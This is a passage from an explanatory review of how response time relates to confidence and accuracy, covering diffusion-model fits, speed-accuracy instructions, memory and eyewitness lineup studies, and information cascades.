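The researchers fitted both models to data from their own two experiments and two older ones. In Medha Shekhar and Dobromir Rahnev's experiment, 20 people judged the tilt of faint gratings. In Pleskac and Busemeyer's, six people compared the lengths of two lines and were told to be either fast or accurate. The Bayes factor in the table measures how strongly the BIC scores favour a real average improvement over none.

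| Data | Average BIC gain from the time penalty | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| Masked gratings | 95.6 | 950 |
| Moving dots | 42.5 | 930 |
| Faint gratings | 39.1 | 2.0 |
| Line lengths | 1,366 | 3.7 |

The evidence is very strong for the first two data sets and weak for the others. The average line-length gain across six people is very large, but its standard deviation is almost as large.

The penalty also addressed two faults in dynWEV. dynWEV predicted that confident errors would be slow, but they were fast, and dynaViTE's predictions were closer to the data. Confident errors made up only 1% to 3% of trials in the first three data sets. For the masked gratings, dynWEV left an average of only 10 milliseconds for seeing the stimulus and moving the joystick, which isn't physically plausible. dynaViTE assigned a quarter of the response time to these two steps.

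The fitted values of λ ranged from near zero for some people to above one for others, without clustering at 0.5 or any other number. They were highest for the masked gratings and lowest for the faint ones. This is odd, because speed and confidence were almost unrelated in the masked-grating task. The researchers conclude that a weak correlation doesn't show that people ignore time, which is logically correct.

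λ may be high for a less interesting reason. In the fitted model, people gathered evidence for about 1.8 seconds, or roughly three-quarters of their response time, from a grating that had disappeared within 133 milliseconds. If the totals grow for too long in the model, dividing them by time would partly correct the error, and λ would come out high whether or not people were keeping track of time.

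### Confidence in errors

Average confidence in wrong answers can help to distinguish the models. In some tasks it rises as the stimulus gets easier, as Kiani and colleagues found. Researchers call this a double increase, because confidence rises for both right and wrong answers. In other tasks it falls, a pattern called a folded X because the lines for right and wrong answers spread apart.

Both of the 2022 experiments produced a double increase. Confidence in errors rose from 14% to 59% of the scale for the masked gratings and from 39% to 87% for the moving dots. The 87% figure is based on only a few dozen answers, because errors on the strongest motion made up 0.1% of all trials. In the faint-grating and line-length data, confidence in errors fell.

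The two-stage model can only predict that confidence in errors falls as the stimulus gets stronger, because late evidence counts against errors most when the stimulus is strong. Race models that base confidence only on the balance of evidence have the same limitation. Lowering confidence for slower decisions pushes confidence in errors up as the stimulus gets stronger, because strong stimuli also speed up wrong decisions. Basing confidence on visibility has the same effect, because an easy stimulus is easy to see even when the person answers wrongly.

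But a model that can produce a pattern may not do so when it also has to fit the rest of the data. The race models with a time term predicted that, as stimuli got stronger, confidence in errors would stay flat for the gratings and rise only slightly for the dots. The two-stage model with a time penalty still predicted a fall in both tasks. dynWEV predicted a rise, but not a steep enough one, and dynaViTE came closer. In these data, then, the speed of errors on strong stimuli was not enough to explain why people felt sure of them.

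Calder-Travis and colleagues attribute the different patterns across tasks to when people rate their confidence. Confidence in errors rises if people give the rating with the choice, because only the time penalty applies, and falls if they give it afterwards, because of late evidence. The dynaViTE researchers suggest that the range of difficulty matters, because visibility is a more useful cue when some trials are much easier than others. Their four data sets allow a rough check of both ideas.

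| Data | When people gave the rating | Accuracy, hardest to easiest | Confidence in errors on easier stimuli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked gratings | With the choice | 50% to 100% | Rises |
| Moving dots | With the choice | 58% to 99% | Rises |
| Faint gratings | With the choice | 67% to 89% | Falls |
| Line lengths | After the choice | 56% to 98% | Falls |

Each explanation fails for one of the four data sets, timing for the faint gratings and range for the line lengths. Together they would account for all four if confidence in errors rises only when people choose and rate at the same moment and difficulty also varies widely. But two conditions could easily fit four data sets by luck, so testing this combined explanation would require an experiment that varies timing and range separately.

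### The case for a single total

Calder-Travis and colleagues argue that explaining confidence requires neither a race nor a second total, because a single total is already the better way to decide and adding up the same evidence twice would be wasteful. If the brain did have two noisy copies of the total, it could decide better by averaging them. The researchers therefore asked whether a single diffusion process could account for confidence if people used Bayesian reasoning to work out their chance of being right from the total and the time.

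In their experiment, 48 people judged which of two flickering clouds had more dots on average. The numbers changed every 50 milliseconds, but the average difference was always 90 dots. This makes the experiment a harder test of the model, because variation in the stimulus from trial to trial can't create a link between speed and confidence. In half of the blocks, people answered when they were ready. In the other half, the experimenters matched the time the clouds stayed on the screen to people's own response times. People rated their confidence after each choice and weren't told whether individual answers were right.

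The researchers registered four predictions in advance:

1. When people decide for themselves when to answer, confidence falls with response time.
2. This relationship is more negative than when the experimenters set the time.
3. When people answer freely, and response time is held constant, evidence from before the decision affects confidence less than evidence that arrives too late for the decision.
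4. Evidence from before the decision matters more when the experimenters set the time than when people answer freely.

The last two are the most distinctive. If a decision happens when a single total reaches a bound, the evidence before that moment always adds up to the same amount. Once we know the decision time, that earlier evidence doesn't help us predict confidence any better. Late evidence can still change the total. When the experimenters set the time, there is no bound, so early evidence still affects confidence.

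All four predictions held, each with p below 10⁻⁷. These results don't rule out a race model. In a race, early evidence also affects the losing total, so it should keep some influence on confidence. A race could still pass the third test, which only required early evidence to have less influence than late evidence. The researchers did not fit any race models.

They compared ten versions of the diffusion model, using the actual dot counts on every trial to predict each rating. *Expressions for Bayesian confidence of drift diffusion observers in fluctuating stimuli tasks* (Calder-Travis, Bogacz and Yeung, 2023) had made this practical by predicting only the rating, not the choice or its time. Once the running total of evidence has crossed a bound, the bounds no longer affect it, and its later position follows a bell curve.

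In the Bayesian versions, confidence depends on

X / (1 − γ + γt)

where X is the final evidence for the choice and γ sets the strength of the time penalty, from none at 0 to dividing by time itself at 1. It has the same form as the log odds for a drift that varies around a known size. A calibrated observer uses the γ that suits the task, while a miscalibrated one has a mistaken idea of how much difficulty varies.

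The four versions with a miscalibrated observer were the best, and the researchers estimate that such versions describe about 82% of people. In the simplest of them, difficulty doesn't vary, so the correct penalty would be zero, but people applied one anyway. Perhaps they mistook the flicker within each trial for differences between trials, and without feedback they had little chance to discover the mistake.

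The blocks with imposed viewing times show the penalty most clearly. Longer viewing made people more accurate, but their confidence didn't change reliably (p = 0.37). A model without a penalty predicts that confidence will rise as evidence accumulates. Dots shown just before the end influenced people's choices about as much as earlier ones did, which suggests that people hadn't stopped watching early. Other experiments have found that confidence rises with imposed viewing time, so the size of the penalty probably depends on the task.

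The winning model reproduces average confidence very well but predicts individual ratings poorly. The researchers sorted each person's ratings into four equally common levels, so guessing would give the actual rating a probability of 25%. The reported likelihoods imply a typical probability of 26.2% for the best models and 25.9% for a calibrated observer with variable drift. Over a person's 640 trials, that difference adds up to odds of about 3,000 to 1 in favor of the best models, even though they leave most of the variation in ratings unexplained.

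### Can a good fit show that people use time?

The evidence for a time penalty depends on what else is in the model. When the dynaViTE researchers added the same penalty to the two-stage model, which leaves out visibility, the Bayes factor for the masked gratings fell from 950 to 0.8, slightly against the penalty, and the factor for the faint gratings was 0.5. They suggest that leaving out visibility can hide the effect of time. That may be so, but leaving out a factor could also make time appear to have an effect when it has none.

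The line-length result also depends on the doubtful assumption that the delay between the choice and the later rating, apart from an allowance for movement, is time spent gathering more evidence. Chen and Rahnev (2023), in *Confidence response times*, examined such delays in three large data sets with 719 people in total and found that people were fastest at giving whichever rating they used most often. Those who mostly chose the lowest rating were quicker to give low ratings than high ones. The delay may therefore partly reflect how practised someone is at pressing a particular key, in which case T in the dynaViTE formula is wrong for the line-length data.

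Even if a model with a time penalty is correct, it doesn't show whether people track time itself, track the rate at which evidence arrives or follow a rule of thumb. The reversed-motion test left the same question open. Simulations of dynaViTE gave nearly the same predictions with a moderately unreliable internal clock as with a perfect one, so the fits are weak evidence of how well people would need to track time.

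Model comparisons are more convincing when they rule out an explanation. Decision time alone can't explain people's ratings, and a freely falling race model with no time term can't explain how ratings vary with speed. To show that time itself lowers confidence, an experiment has to change the time, as the reversed-motion test did. Imposed viewing times also change the amount of evidence, so separating the two effects requires a model.

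## When slower answers are the more confident ones

People who look at something for longer gather more evidence, so a slower answer can be a better one. The same is true when people set their own pace but have a reason to change it. For example, people who are told to hurry usually answer faster and less accurately, so they should be less sure of their answers. The usual link between speed and confidence is therefore reversed when hurried answers are compared with careful ones.

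### One bound for careful answers, another for hurried ones

In the drift-diffusion model, people hurry by lowering the bound. For a question with a drift rate of v = 1, lowering the bound from 1 to 0.5 cuts the mean decision time from 0.76 seconds to 0.23 and accuracy from 88% to 73%.

Most experiments also mix easy and hard questions, so both relationships appear in the same data. The table shows the chance that an answer is right when, as before, half the questions are hard (v = 0.5) and half are easy (v = 2).

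| | Careful answers (bound 1) | Hurried answers (bound 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| After 0.2 seconds | 91% | 75% |
| After 0.5 seconds | 87% | 72% |
| After 1 second | 82% | 67% |
| All answers | 86% | 75% |
| Mean decision time | 0.70 seconds | 0.22 seconds |

Whether people are being careful or hurrying, their slower answers are less likely to be right. But careful answers are slower on average than hurried ones, and more likely to be right. An answer that took half a second has an 87% chance of being right if the person was being careful and a 72% chance if they were hurrying, so an onlooker can't judge how far to trust it from response time alone.

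If all the questions are equally hard, accuracy rises with response time when the two conditions are pooled. Suppose v = 1 throughout and people hurry on half the trials. Decisions that take a tenth of a second are then right 74% of the time, and about 94% of them are hurried. Decisions that take a full second are right 87% of the time, and only 7% of them are hurried.

### Telling people to be fast or accurate

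Early experiments did not find that people were less confident when they hurried. Packer (1984), in *Performance Changes in Perceptual Discrimination and Identification*, describes studies by Garrett in 1922, Johnson in 1939 and Festinger in 1943, in which people were slower and more accurate when they were more cautious, but no more confident. The way people used the rating scale may explain this, because all three studies changed the level of caution between sessions. Someone who has to use the whole of a percentage scale may rate their surest answer in each session 100 and their least sure 0, whether or not they were hurrying. Their average rating would then hardly change.

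Douglas Vickers and Packer got round this in an experiment published in 1982 by alternating the two instructions within a session. People were less confident when they had to be fast. In a similar experiment described in Packer's thesis, twenty students judged which of two lines was longer, at five levels of difficulty. A red lamp meant they should be as accurate as possible, a green lamp meant they should be as quick as possible, and a buzzer marked each change. After practice, they completed six blocks of 100 trials, alternating between the two instructions, and Packer analysed the last four. This time the instruction reliably affected confidence as well as accuracy and response time.

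Under any one instruction, people can still be more confident in their faster answers. In another of Packer's experiments, the instructions stressed speed for one of the two possible answers and accuracy for the other, and swapped them between blocks. For each of 20 people, Packer plotted confidence against response time separately for each answer in each block. Of the 160 lines fitted to these plots, 141 sloped downwards, meaning that confidence fell as response time rose. These 141 were split almost evenly between the two sets of instructions. Average confidence did not change with the instructions, perhaps because they shifted response times by only 100 to 150 milliseconds.

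Confidence falls with decision time within a condition, but rises with it between conditions that make people take more or less time. Pleskac and Busemeyer (2010) listed both relationships among the findings that any theory of confidence should explain. In *Experimental paradigms emphasising state or process limitations*, Vickers, Smith and colleagues (1985) likewise found a clear difference between "macro-functions", which compare whole conditions, and "micro-functions", which compare the answers within one. The difference appeared both when the experimenter decided how much people saw and when people decided for themselves.

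The strength of the link within a condition can change too. *Recognition instructions and recognition practice can alter the confidence--response time relationship* (Shaw, McClure and Wilkens, 2001) reports three experiments on recognising faces. In all three, the correlation between confidence and response time depended on the test instructions.

People who rate their confidence after choosing can also partly make up for a hurried choice. Pleskac and Busemeyer found that people took longer over the rating after a hurried choice, and that their ratings then separated right answers from wrong ones better. In their two-stage model, people gather more evidence during the extra time.

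A formula from the previous section gives another reason why hurrying might barely lower confidence. An observer who thinks every drift rate equally likely should put their chance of being right at Φ(x/√t), where x is the evidence at the bound and t is the decision time. With v = 1 and a bound of 1, the formula gives 87% for a decision of average length, close to the true accuracy of 88%. Lowering the bound to 0.5 reduces true accuracy to 73%, but the formula still gives 85% for a decision of average length at that bound. The observer has half as much evidence, but it arrived so quickly that the question seems easy.

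### Hurrying changes more than the bound

The worked examples assume that a person in a hurry only lowers the bound. *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model* (Rafiei and Rahnev, 2021) tested this with far more data than usual. Twenty people each completed 5,000 trials, judging which way a striped patch was tilted after seeing it for 33 milliseconds. The patches had five levels of contrast, and penalties for slow answers created five levels of speed pressure, from none to so much that people did little better than guessing. The main analyses excluded five people who could not answer fast enough under the most extreme pressure.

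When Rafiei and Rahnev fitted the diffusion model separately to each condition, speed pressure changed every part of it. Between the second-fastest condition and the slowest, the drift rate changed slightly more than the bound did (by 2.89 standard deviations against 2.45), and the time for seeing and moving also changed a lot. These estimates may be off, because even the most flexible version of the model fitted the data imperfectly, and a poor fit can attribute a change to the wrong parameter. But if hurrying does lower the drift rate, some of the lost accuracy doesn't show up in response time. In the example with v = 1, suppose that the drift falls to 0.8 when the bound falls to 0.5. Accuracy then drops to 69%, rather than the 73% it would be if the drift stayed at 1, but the mean decision time is about 0.24 seconds either way.

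They also compared right and wrong answers, which matters more for anyone who wants to use speed as a signal. With no speed pressure, errors were 51 milliseconds slower than right answers on average, which is the usual pattern. In the second-fastest condition, where responses took about 0.38 seconds, errors were 38 milliseconds faster. So under moderate pressure the quicker answers were less trustworthy, even among answers given under the same instruction. In the standard fits, changing only the bound could not reproduce this switch. Simulations produced it when both the drift and the starting point varied between trials, but only if the variation in the starting point stayed constant when the bound was lowered. In that case, some decisions at very low bounds would begin beyond the bound, before any evidence had arrived.

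### Effort the item demands and effort people choose

People also slow down without being told to, either because a question is hard or because they care about getting it right. Koriat, Ma’ayan and Nussinson (2006), in *The Intricate Relationships Between Monitoring and Control in Metacognition*, argue that these two kinds of effort have opposite effects on confidence. Most of their work concerns learning. People study word pairs for as long as they like and then estimate how likely they are to remember each pair, which is called a judgment of learning.

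In an unpublished study that Koriat ran in 1983, one group studied pairs at their own pace. Each member of a second group saw every pair for the same length of time, the average that a partner in the first group had taken. The first group spent longer on the harder pairs, but the extra time didn't close the gap with the easier ones. The correlation between a pair's rated ease and how often people recalled it was 0.82 when people chose their own times and 0.76 with fixed times. The longer the first group studied a pair, the less often the second group tended to recall it, with a correlation of −0.80. These results did not fit the common view that learners monitor how well they know a pair and keep studying until they know it well enough. On that view, time spent on a pair should raise the judgment, or at least bring hard pairs up to the level of easy ones.

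In a second experiment, the learners gave judgments of learning, which are predictions of how well they would remember each pair. These correlated almost perfectly with the pairs' rated ease (0.95). The learners spent more time on hard pairs but still expected to forget them.

Koriat and his co-authors distinguish two kinds of effort. In data-driven effort, learners give each item the time it "calls for", and discover that it is hard by noticing how much effort it takes. This should lower their confidence, because people treat a struggle as a bad sign. Goal-driven effort is effort that people choose to invest, for a reward or because an answer matters, and it should raise confidence. In the drift-diffusion model, data-driven effort resembles a low drift rate and goal-driven effort resembles a raised bound, though learning a word pair is not a choice between two options.

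An experimenter can observe both kinds of effort at once by offering different rewards for different items. People should spend longer on an item with a larger reward and feel surer of it, but among items with the same reward, they should feel less sure of the ones that took longer. The researchers tested this with word pairs and then with problems to solve, where people rated their confidence in each solution. They report evidence for both kinds of effort in the same situation. Koriat, Ackerman and colleagues (2014) start from that result to ask when children learn to tell the two apart.

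Severe time limits can reverse the relationship among items as well. Rushed learners tend to skip the hard items and spend their time on the easier ones. Koriat, Ma'ayan and Nussinson therefore predicted that learners under time pressure would give higher judgments of learning to the items they studied longer, even among items worth the same reward.

People must have some idea of why they took so long if they respond to the two kinds of effort in opposite ways. *Knowing by Doing* (Koriat, 2015) adds that the judgment rests on felt effort, and that study time is a good indicator of that effort only when the item sets the pace. People can also get the reason wrong. In a 1991 experiment by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues, people asked to recall 12 examples of their own assertive behaviour later rated themselves as less assertive than people asked to recall six. The task was hard because of the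 experimenter's request, but people apparently took the difficulty as information about themselves.

### Settling for less as time passes

Rakefet Ackerman, who co-wrote the study with children, published a different explanation of slow, unconfident answers in the same year. In Ackerman's account, people working on a problem aim for a certain level of confidence but lower that target the longer they work. Someone might hold out for 90% confidence in the first half-minute and accept 60% after two minutes. The slowest answers are then the least confident, even though the person was pursuing a goal throughout.

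Ackerman asked people to rate their confidence while they worked on a problem as well as at the end. Confidence rose as they worked, yet the problems that took longest still ended with the lowest confidence. Both findings fit a falling standard, meaning that people require less confidence before answering as time passes. More work on a problem raises confidence, but the problems that take a long time are those where confidence never reached the earlier, higher standard. The pattern remained when people could answer "don't know", so it was not only due to their being forced to give bad answers. Ackerman accepts that felt difficulty explains the pattern in simple tasks, such as memorising familiar word pairs, and proposes the falling standard for complex ones.

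A falling bound has the same effect in the drift-diffusion model, even without variation in difficulty. The earlier likelihood argument still works if the bound depends on time, and gives odds of exp(2va(t)) that an answer is correct, where a(t) is the height of the bound when the decision is made. If v = 1 and the bound falls from 1 to 0.5, early answers are right 88% of the time and late ones 73%. Lowering the bound before starting, as in the speed experiments, makes answers faster and less accurate overall, while lowering it during the task makes the slower answers less accurate than the faster ones.

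### Waiting as a bet on the answer

Response time does not reliably track either confidence or accuracy when one changes without a matching change in the other. Rahnev reviews experiments of this kind in *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making*. In several, including the one with volatile dot motion, response time tracked confidence. In an experiment by Rollwage and colleagues that strengthened the motion in both directions at once, it tracked accuracy. In a set of experiments by Xue and colleagues, it tracked confidence in some cases and accuracy in others, and sometimes fell in between.

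We can therefore use response time to measure confidence only when we know what made the person stop. A slow answer is doubtful if the question was hard, but it may be among the best if the person required more evidence before answering. An experimenter who controls the stopping rule can also choose one under which longer times mean more confidence.

In 2014, Armin Lak, Adam Kepecs and colleagues measured how long rats would wait for a reward after making a choice. Each rat sniffed a mixture of two odours and went left or right depending on which was stronger. After a correct choice, a drop of water came after an unpredictable delay. After a wrong choice, no water came, and the rat could give up at any time and start another trial. The experimenters also withheld the water after a small share of correct choices to see how long the rat would wait.

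The rats waited longer after right choices than after wrong ones. With easier mixtures, they waited longer after right choices and gave up sooner after wrong ones, the same folded-X pattern found in some human ratings. When the researchers temporarily silenced the orbitofrontal cortex, where earlier recordings had shown signs of confidence, the rats chose as accurately as before, but their waiting times were much less related to whether they were right.

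A short calculation shows why waiting should follow confidence. Suppose that the delay after a right choice has an exponential distribution with mean τ, so that water which has not yet come is equally likely to come in the next moment however long the rat has waited. Let c be the chance that the choice was right. Every moment without water makes an error more likely, and after a time t

odds that the choice was right = [c / (1 − c)] × exp(−t/τ)

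The rat does best to leave when these odds fall to some level k, where starting a new trial becomes the better prospect. Solving for t gives

waiting time = τ × [log odds of c − log k]

If the average delay is 2 seconds and the rat leaves when its chance of being right has dropped to 20%, it should wait 4.8 seconds after a choice that was 73% likely to be right and 6.8 seconds after one that was 88% likely. Waiting time rises linearly with the log odds, so it is a graded measure of confidence.

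People do something similar when they can't recall a name. Several experiments cited by Koriat and colleagues found that people search their memory for longer when they feel they know the name than when they don't. The usual interpretation is that the feeling keeps them searching, as the rat's confidence keeps it waiting. Koriat has argued instead that people start searching anyway, and the fragments that come to mind produce the feeling.

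The level k depends on what else the rat could be doing. If water becomes easier to get on the next trial, k goes up and every wait gets shorter by the same amount, without any change in confidence. The order of the waits within a session stays the same, so their AUROC doesn't change. But a four-second wait from one session and a six-second wait from another may reflect the same confidence.

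## Reading other people's speed: memory tests, eyewitnesses and information cascades

An onlooker can see how long someone took to answer, but usually can't see whether the question was hard or the person was being careful. The time may still help the onlooker decide how far to trust the answer. Memory tests are a good way to measure how much it helps, because the experimenter knows which answers are right.

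### Telling old words from new ones

In a recognition test, people study a list of items and later say whether each item on a second list is old or new. They tend to answer faster when they are more confident. In a test with 100 pictures, described in *Dataset of human medial temporal lobe single neuron activity*, correct answers given with high confidence took 1.1 seconds on average, compared with 2.0 seconds for answers given with low confidence.

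Weidemann and Kahana (2016), in *Assessing recognition memory using confidence ratings and response times*, compared the two measures in 171 young adults over 3,120 sessions. Participants said aloud whether they had studied each word, using "pess" for yes and "po" for no so that both answers began with the same sound and a microphone could time them equally well. They then rated their confidence from 1 to 5. On average, they took 0.77 seconds to recognise a studied word and 0.94 seconds to mistake a new word for a studied one.

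To use the times as a measure of memory, the researchers put fast "old" answers at one end of a scale, fast "new" answers at the other, and slow answers of both kinds in the middle. They then calculated an AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen studied word ranks above a randomly chosen new one. The answers separate the words to some extent even without the times. If H is the share of studied words that a person calls old and F is the share of new words that they call old, then counting ties as half gives

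AUROC from the answers alone = (1 + H − F) / 2

This baseline was about 0.87. Adding response times raised it to about 0.89, and adding confidence ratings raised it to about 0.93, so the times added roughly a third as much information as the ratings. Miyoshi and colleagues' figure for perceptual choices was two-thirds, but they used a different measure.

Weidemann and Kahana also measured how well ratings and response times distinguished right answers from wrong ones, separately for words people called old and words they called new. Both signals beat chance in both cases, and both worked better for "old" answers. Going by the reported test statistics, the AUROC was higher for ratings than for response times, by about 0.18 for "old" answers and 0.07 for "new" ones. People whose ratings were more informative also tended to have more informative response times, with correlations of 0.45 for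 "old" answers and 0.56 for "new" ones.

In some sessions, response times did worse than chance, with an AUROC well below 0.5. Weidemann and Kahana examined some of these sessions and found that people often called new words old and tended to answer quickly, especially when wrong, which suggests guessing. Someone who guesses in half a second knows it was a guess and can give a low confidence rating, but an observer sees only a quick answer. Errors made under time pressure cause the same problem.

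### Slow reading or slow remembering?

Response time in a memory test also includes the time spent reading the word and pressing a key or speaking. This part, called non-decision time, is unrelated to whether the memory is right. Hu, Yang and Luo (2022), in *Retrospective confidence rating about memory performance*, tested whether it affects people's confidence anyway. They reanalysed six published experiments on memory for words, using the drift-diffusion model to estimate a drift rate and a non-decision time for every trial.

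Confidence rose with drift rate in all six experiments. It also tended to fall as non-decision time rose, an effect that was statistically detectable in four of them. Across all the data, an extra 100 milliseconds of non-decision time went with a rating about 0.37 points lower on a six-point scale. The researchers conclude that people partly mistake slow reading or responding for slow remembering, which makes their ratings less accurate. In one experiment, the correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.27 to 0.29 when they removed the influence of non-decision time, and fell to 0.09 when they removed the influence of drift.

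These estimates need some caution because each trial provides only one response time and one answer, from which the model must estimate two parameters. The model also counts evidence for the right answer as positive drift and evidence for the wrong answer as negative, so a trial's estimated drift depends partly on whether the person got it right. Removing drift from the ratings therefore removes much of their link with accuracy almost by construction.

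Hu and colleagues also ran two new experiments, with 31 people in each, that changed reading time directly. People saw two words and chose the one they had studied. On half the trials the words were hard to read, either blurred or set in Sans Forgetica, a font designed to slow readers down. This raised estimated non-decision time without reliably changing accuracy, drift or the bound. Average confidence did not change reliably either (p = 0.25 for blurring and 0.06 for the font).

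The researchers argue that two effects cancelled out. In their analysis, longer non-decision time lowered confidence, but hard-to-read words also raised it in some other way, perhaps because people took the extra effort as a sign that they were probably right. That is possible, but neither experiment clearly supported the simple prediction that slower reading would lower confidence.

### The 10-to-12-second rule for eyewitnesses

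Police often test a witness's memory with a lineup of a suspect and several "fillers", who are known to be innocent. The witness can pick the suspect, pick a filler or reject the whole lineup. In 2002, David Dunning and Scott Perretta proposed that a cutoff of 10 to 12 seconds best separates accurate identifications from inaccurate ones, and that nearly 90% of identifications made within that time are accurate. They argued that accurate witnesses tend to recognise a face automatically, while mistaken witnesses are more likely to deliberate.

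Later experiments confirmed that accurate identifications are faster, but they did not support a single cut-off for all cases. *Eyewitness Identification Accuracy and Response Latency: The Unruly 10-12-Second Rule* (Weber, Brewer and colleagues, 2004) analysed data from 3,213 participants who acted as witnesses in experiments. The best cut-off ranged from 5 to 29 seconds, and even the best one often separated accurate from inaccurate identifications poorly.

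Brewer, Caon and colleagues (2006), in *Eyewitness identification accuracy and response latency*, deliberately shifted the cut-off by changing the test. It was 13 seconds when witnesses saw the lineup immediately and 36 seconds when they waited 15 minutes. Witnesses also took longer when the lineup contained more faces. If a larger lineup adds ten seconds to every identification, applying a fixed 12-second limit would reject many accurate witnesses.

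### Does speed help when the witness is already confident?

Seale-Carlisle, Colloff and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence and Response Time as Indicators of Eyewitness Identification Accuracy*, dropped the cut-off and plotted accuracy against response time, as researchers already did with confidence. In their laboratory study, 890 people watched a 28-second video of a man spraying graffiti, played Tetris for five minutes and then saw a six-person lineup. For each range of response times, the researchers calculated

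accuracy of suspect identifications = C / (C + F/6)

where C is the number of people who picked the culprit when he was there, and F is the number who picked anyone when he was not. An innocent suspect in a fair lineup should attract a sixth of the mistaken picks, which is why the formula divides F by six.

The formula assumes that half of all lineups contain the culprit. Across all response times, people picked the culprit in 62% of the lineups that contained him, and would have picked an innocent suspect in an estimated 5% of the others, which gives an accuracy of about 93%. If only a quarter of lineups contained the culprit, the same witnesses' accuracy would be about 81%. The probability that a quick identification is right therefore depends on how often lineups contain the culprit, even if every witness follows the same procedure.

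Accuracy fell steadily as response time rose. Slower identifications were also less accurate among highly confident witnesses, but this difference was statistically reliable only when the researchers counted every filler pick as a mistaken identification (p = 0.010), not when they counted only a sixth of them.

The same researchers then analysed real lineups from the Houston police, run by officers who did not know which person was the suspect. Nobody knows for certain which suspects were guilty, but picking a filler is always a mistake. Highly confident witnesses picked the suspect 49 times and a filler 9 times. Witnesses with low confidence picked the suspect 6 times and a filler 24 times. If a guess is equally likely to land on any of the six faces, there should be about one guessed suspect pick for every five filler picks. By that estimate, about two of the 49 suspect picks made with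 high confidence were guesses, compared with about five of the six made with low confidence.

Officers had recorded response times, in five-second intervals, for 141 of the lineups. Highly confident witnesses who made an identification in under 5 seconds picked the suspect more often than those who took over 15 seconds (p = 0.019). The trend was similar at lower confidence but not statistically significant. Seale-Carlisle and colleagues recommend that police record both confidence and response time at the first lineup.

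If only one is available, confidence is a better guide to accuracy than response time. *Comparing the strength of the confidence-accuracy versus response time-accuracy relationship* (Carlson, Lockamyeir and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot and three main experiments with 456 students in total. Each student completed 36 or 40 rounds of seeing a face, doing another task for a minute or two and then trying to identify the face. Some saw lineups, and others saw "showups", in which the witness judges a single person. The researchers divided the answers into three groups by confidence and three by speed. The table gives accuracy for the least and most confident groups, and for the least and most accurate speed groups.

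| | Identifications, by confidence | Identifications, by speed | Rejections, by confidence | Rejections, by speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 61% to 95% | 78% to 93% | 73% to 94% | 86% to 88% |
| Experiment 1 | 64% to 96% | 78% to 91% | 77% to 92% | 83% to 87% |
| Experiment 2 | 66% to 93% | 74% to 86% | 74% to 81% | 76% to 77% |
| Experiment 3 | 69% to 93% | 76% to 79% | 60% to 73% | 64% to 68% |

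We learn very little from the speed of a witness who says the culprit isn't there, just as speed was less informative for "new" answers in the word experiments. Even for identifications, speed was almost uninformative in Experiment 3, where two-thirds of the faces each student studied were blurry or grainy.

Speed still added information once confidence was known, but mainly when confidence was high. Fast, highly confident identifications were more accurate than slow, highly confident ones in all three main experiments, while speed made a detectable difference among low-confidence identifications in only one. Carlson and colleagues suggest that response time is the weaker signal because it includes the time witnesses spend looking over the faces and comparing them with memory, as well as deciding. Eye-tracking studies described in *Reflector variables in augmented reality lineups* support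 part of this explanation, since witnesses compare fewer faces before a correct identification than before a mistaken one.

### Fast, confident and wrong

Fast, confident identifications are the most accurate kind, but some are still wrong. The nine highly confident filler picks in Houston show that witnesses to real crimes can be sure about someone who is known to be innocent. In Carlson and colleagues' experiments, 4% to 7% of the most confident identifications of a suspect were mistaken, even though the students had seen the face only minutes earlier.

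Checking response times will catch some of these mistakes, but it may not catch the ones caused by resemblance. If an innocent suspect looks a lot like the culprit, evidence for the wrong face builds up quickly. In the models described earlier, that makes the wrong answer both fast and confident. Speed and confidence are then both misleading because they depend on the same evidence.

The choice of fillers can make this worse. In the first main experiment, students who had seen a face for one second picked an innocent suspect who looked like the culprit from 10% of fair lineups, but from 23% of lineups whose fillers resembled the culprit less closely. In the second experiment, the rates were 13% and 19%. Carlson and colleagues also cite studies in which conditions such as a distant view, poor face recognition or a familiar innocent suspect led to confident mistakes.

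### When people copy earlier choices

Speed can also reveal what someone knew before choosing. Suppose people choose one after another between A and B, one of which is correct, and each has a private clue that is right two times out of three. Each clue for A doubles the odds in favour of A, and each clue for B halves them. If the first two people choose A, the third can infer that both had clues for A, which makes the odds 4 to 1. A private clue for B would only lower the odds to 2 to 1, so the third person should choose A whatever their own clue. Everyone after that should do the same, so their choices reveal nothing about their clues. Economists call this an information cascade. It starts on the wrong answer if the first two clues are wrong, which happens one time in nine.

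Response times can reveal some of the lost information, because copying the crowd is easier for someone whose own clue agrees with it. Suppose that the third person also chooses A, and the fourth has a clue for B. Without response times, the third choice adds no information, and the odds are still 2 to 1 in favour of A. If the third person chose quickly and so probably had a clue for A, the odds rise to nearly 4 to 1. If that person hesitated and so probably had a clue for B, the odds fall to nearly even, and the fourth person has much less reason to copy.

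Frydman and Krajbich (2022), in *Using Response Times to Infer Others’ Private Information*, tested this with 72 students in groups of eight. A correct choice earned $1. Each student played 15 rounds in which the screen showed only the earlier choices and 15 in which it also showed how long each choice had taken. Every turn lasted ten seconds however fast the person chose, so students couldn't infer the hidden times from the length of a turn.

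The times did contain private information. In the rounds with hidden times, people who went along with the majority took 1.9 seconds on average if their clue agreed with it and 3.9 seconds if it didn't.

People also used the information when they could see it, without being told how to interpret it. The next table shows how often people in the fourth to eighth positions followed their own clue when it disagreed with the choice just before theirs. "Slow" means at or above the median of about 2 seconds.

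| | Previous person was fast | Previous person was slow |
|---|---|---|
| Times visible | 33.1% | 65.5% |
| Times hidden | 38.0% | 42.7% |

When people could see how long others took to choose, they were about twice as likely to trust their own clue after a slow choice as after a fast one. When the times were hidden, the difference was small and not statistically reliable (p = 0.41), so the larger difference can't be due only to other features of the rounds with slow choices.

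Seeing the times didn't help people much overall. In the same situations, they earned 58 cents per choice with visible times and 56 cents without, a difference that could easily be chance. Frydman and Krajbich's simulations suggest that even if the times had revealed every clue perfectly, average earnings would have risen only from about 64 to 68 cents. But when the first two clues were both wrong, seeing the times raised earnings from 11 to 30 cents (p = 0.008) because people were more likely to stop following the crowd.

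The researchers found no evidence that people who chose slowly were thinking more carefully, which would have made copying them sensible. Slower choices were less often correct. After the researchers accounted for how strongly the earlier choices favoured or opposed a person's clue, speed and accuracy weren't reliably related. People who were slower on average weren't more accurate. Krajbich warns in Medical Xpress' *When to break from the herd* (2021) that for other kinds of decisions, a longer wait could indicate a more thoughtful choice.

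### Hiding hesitation

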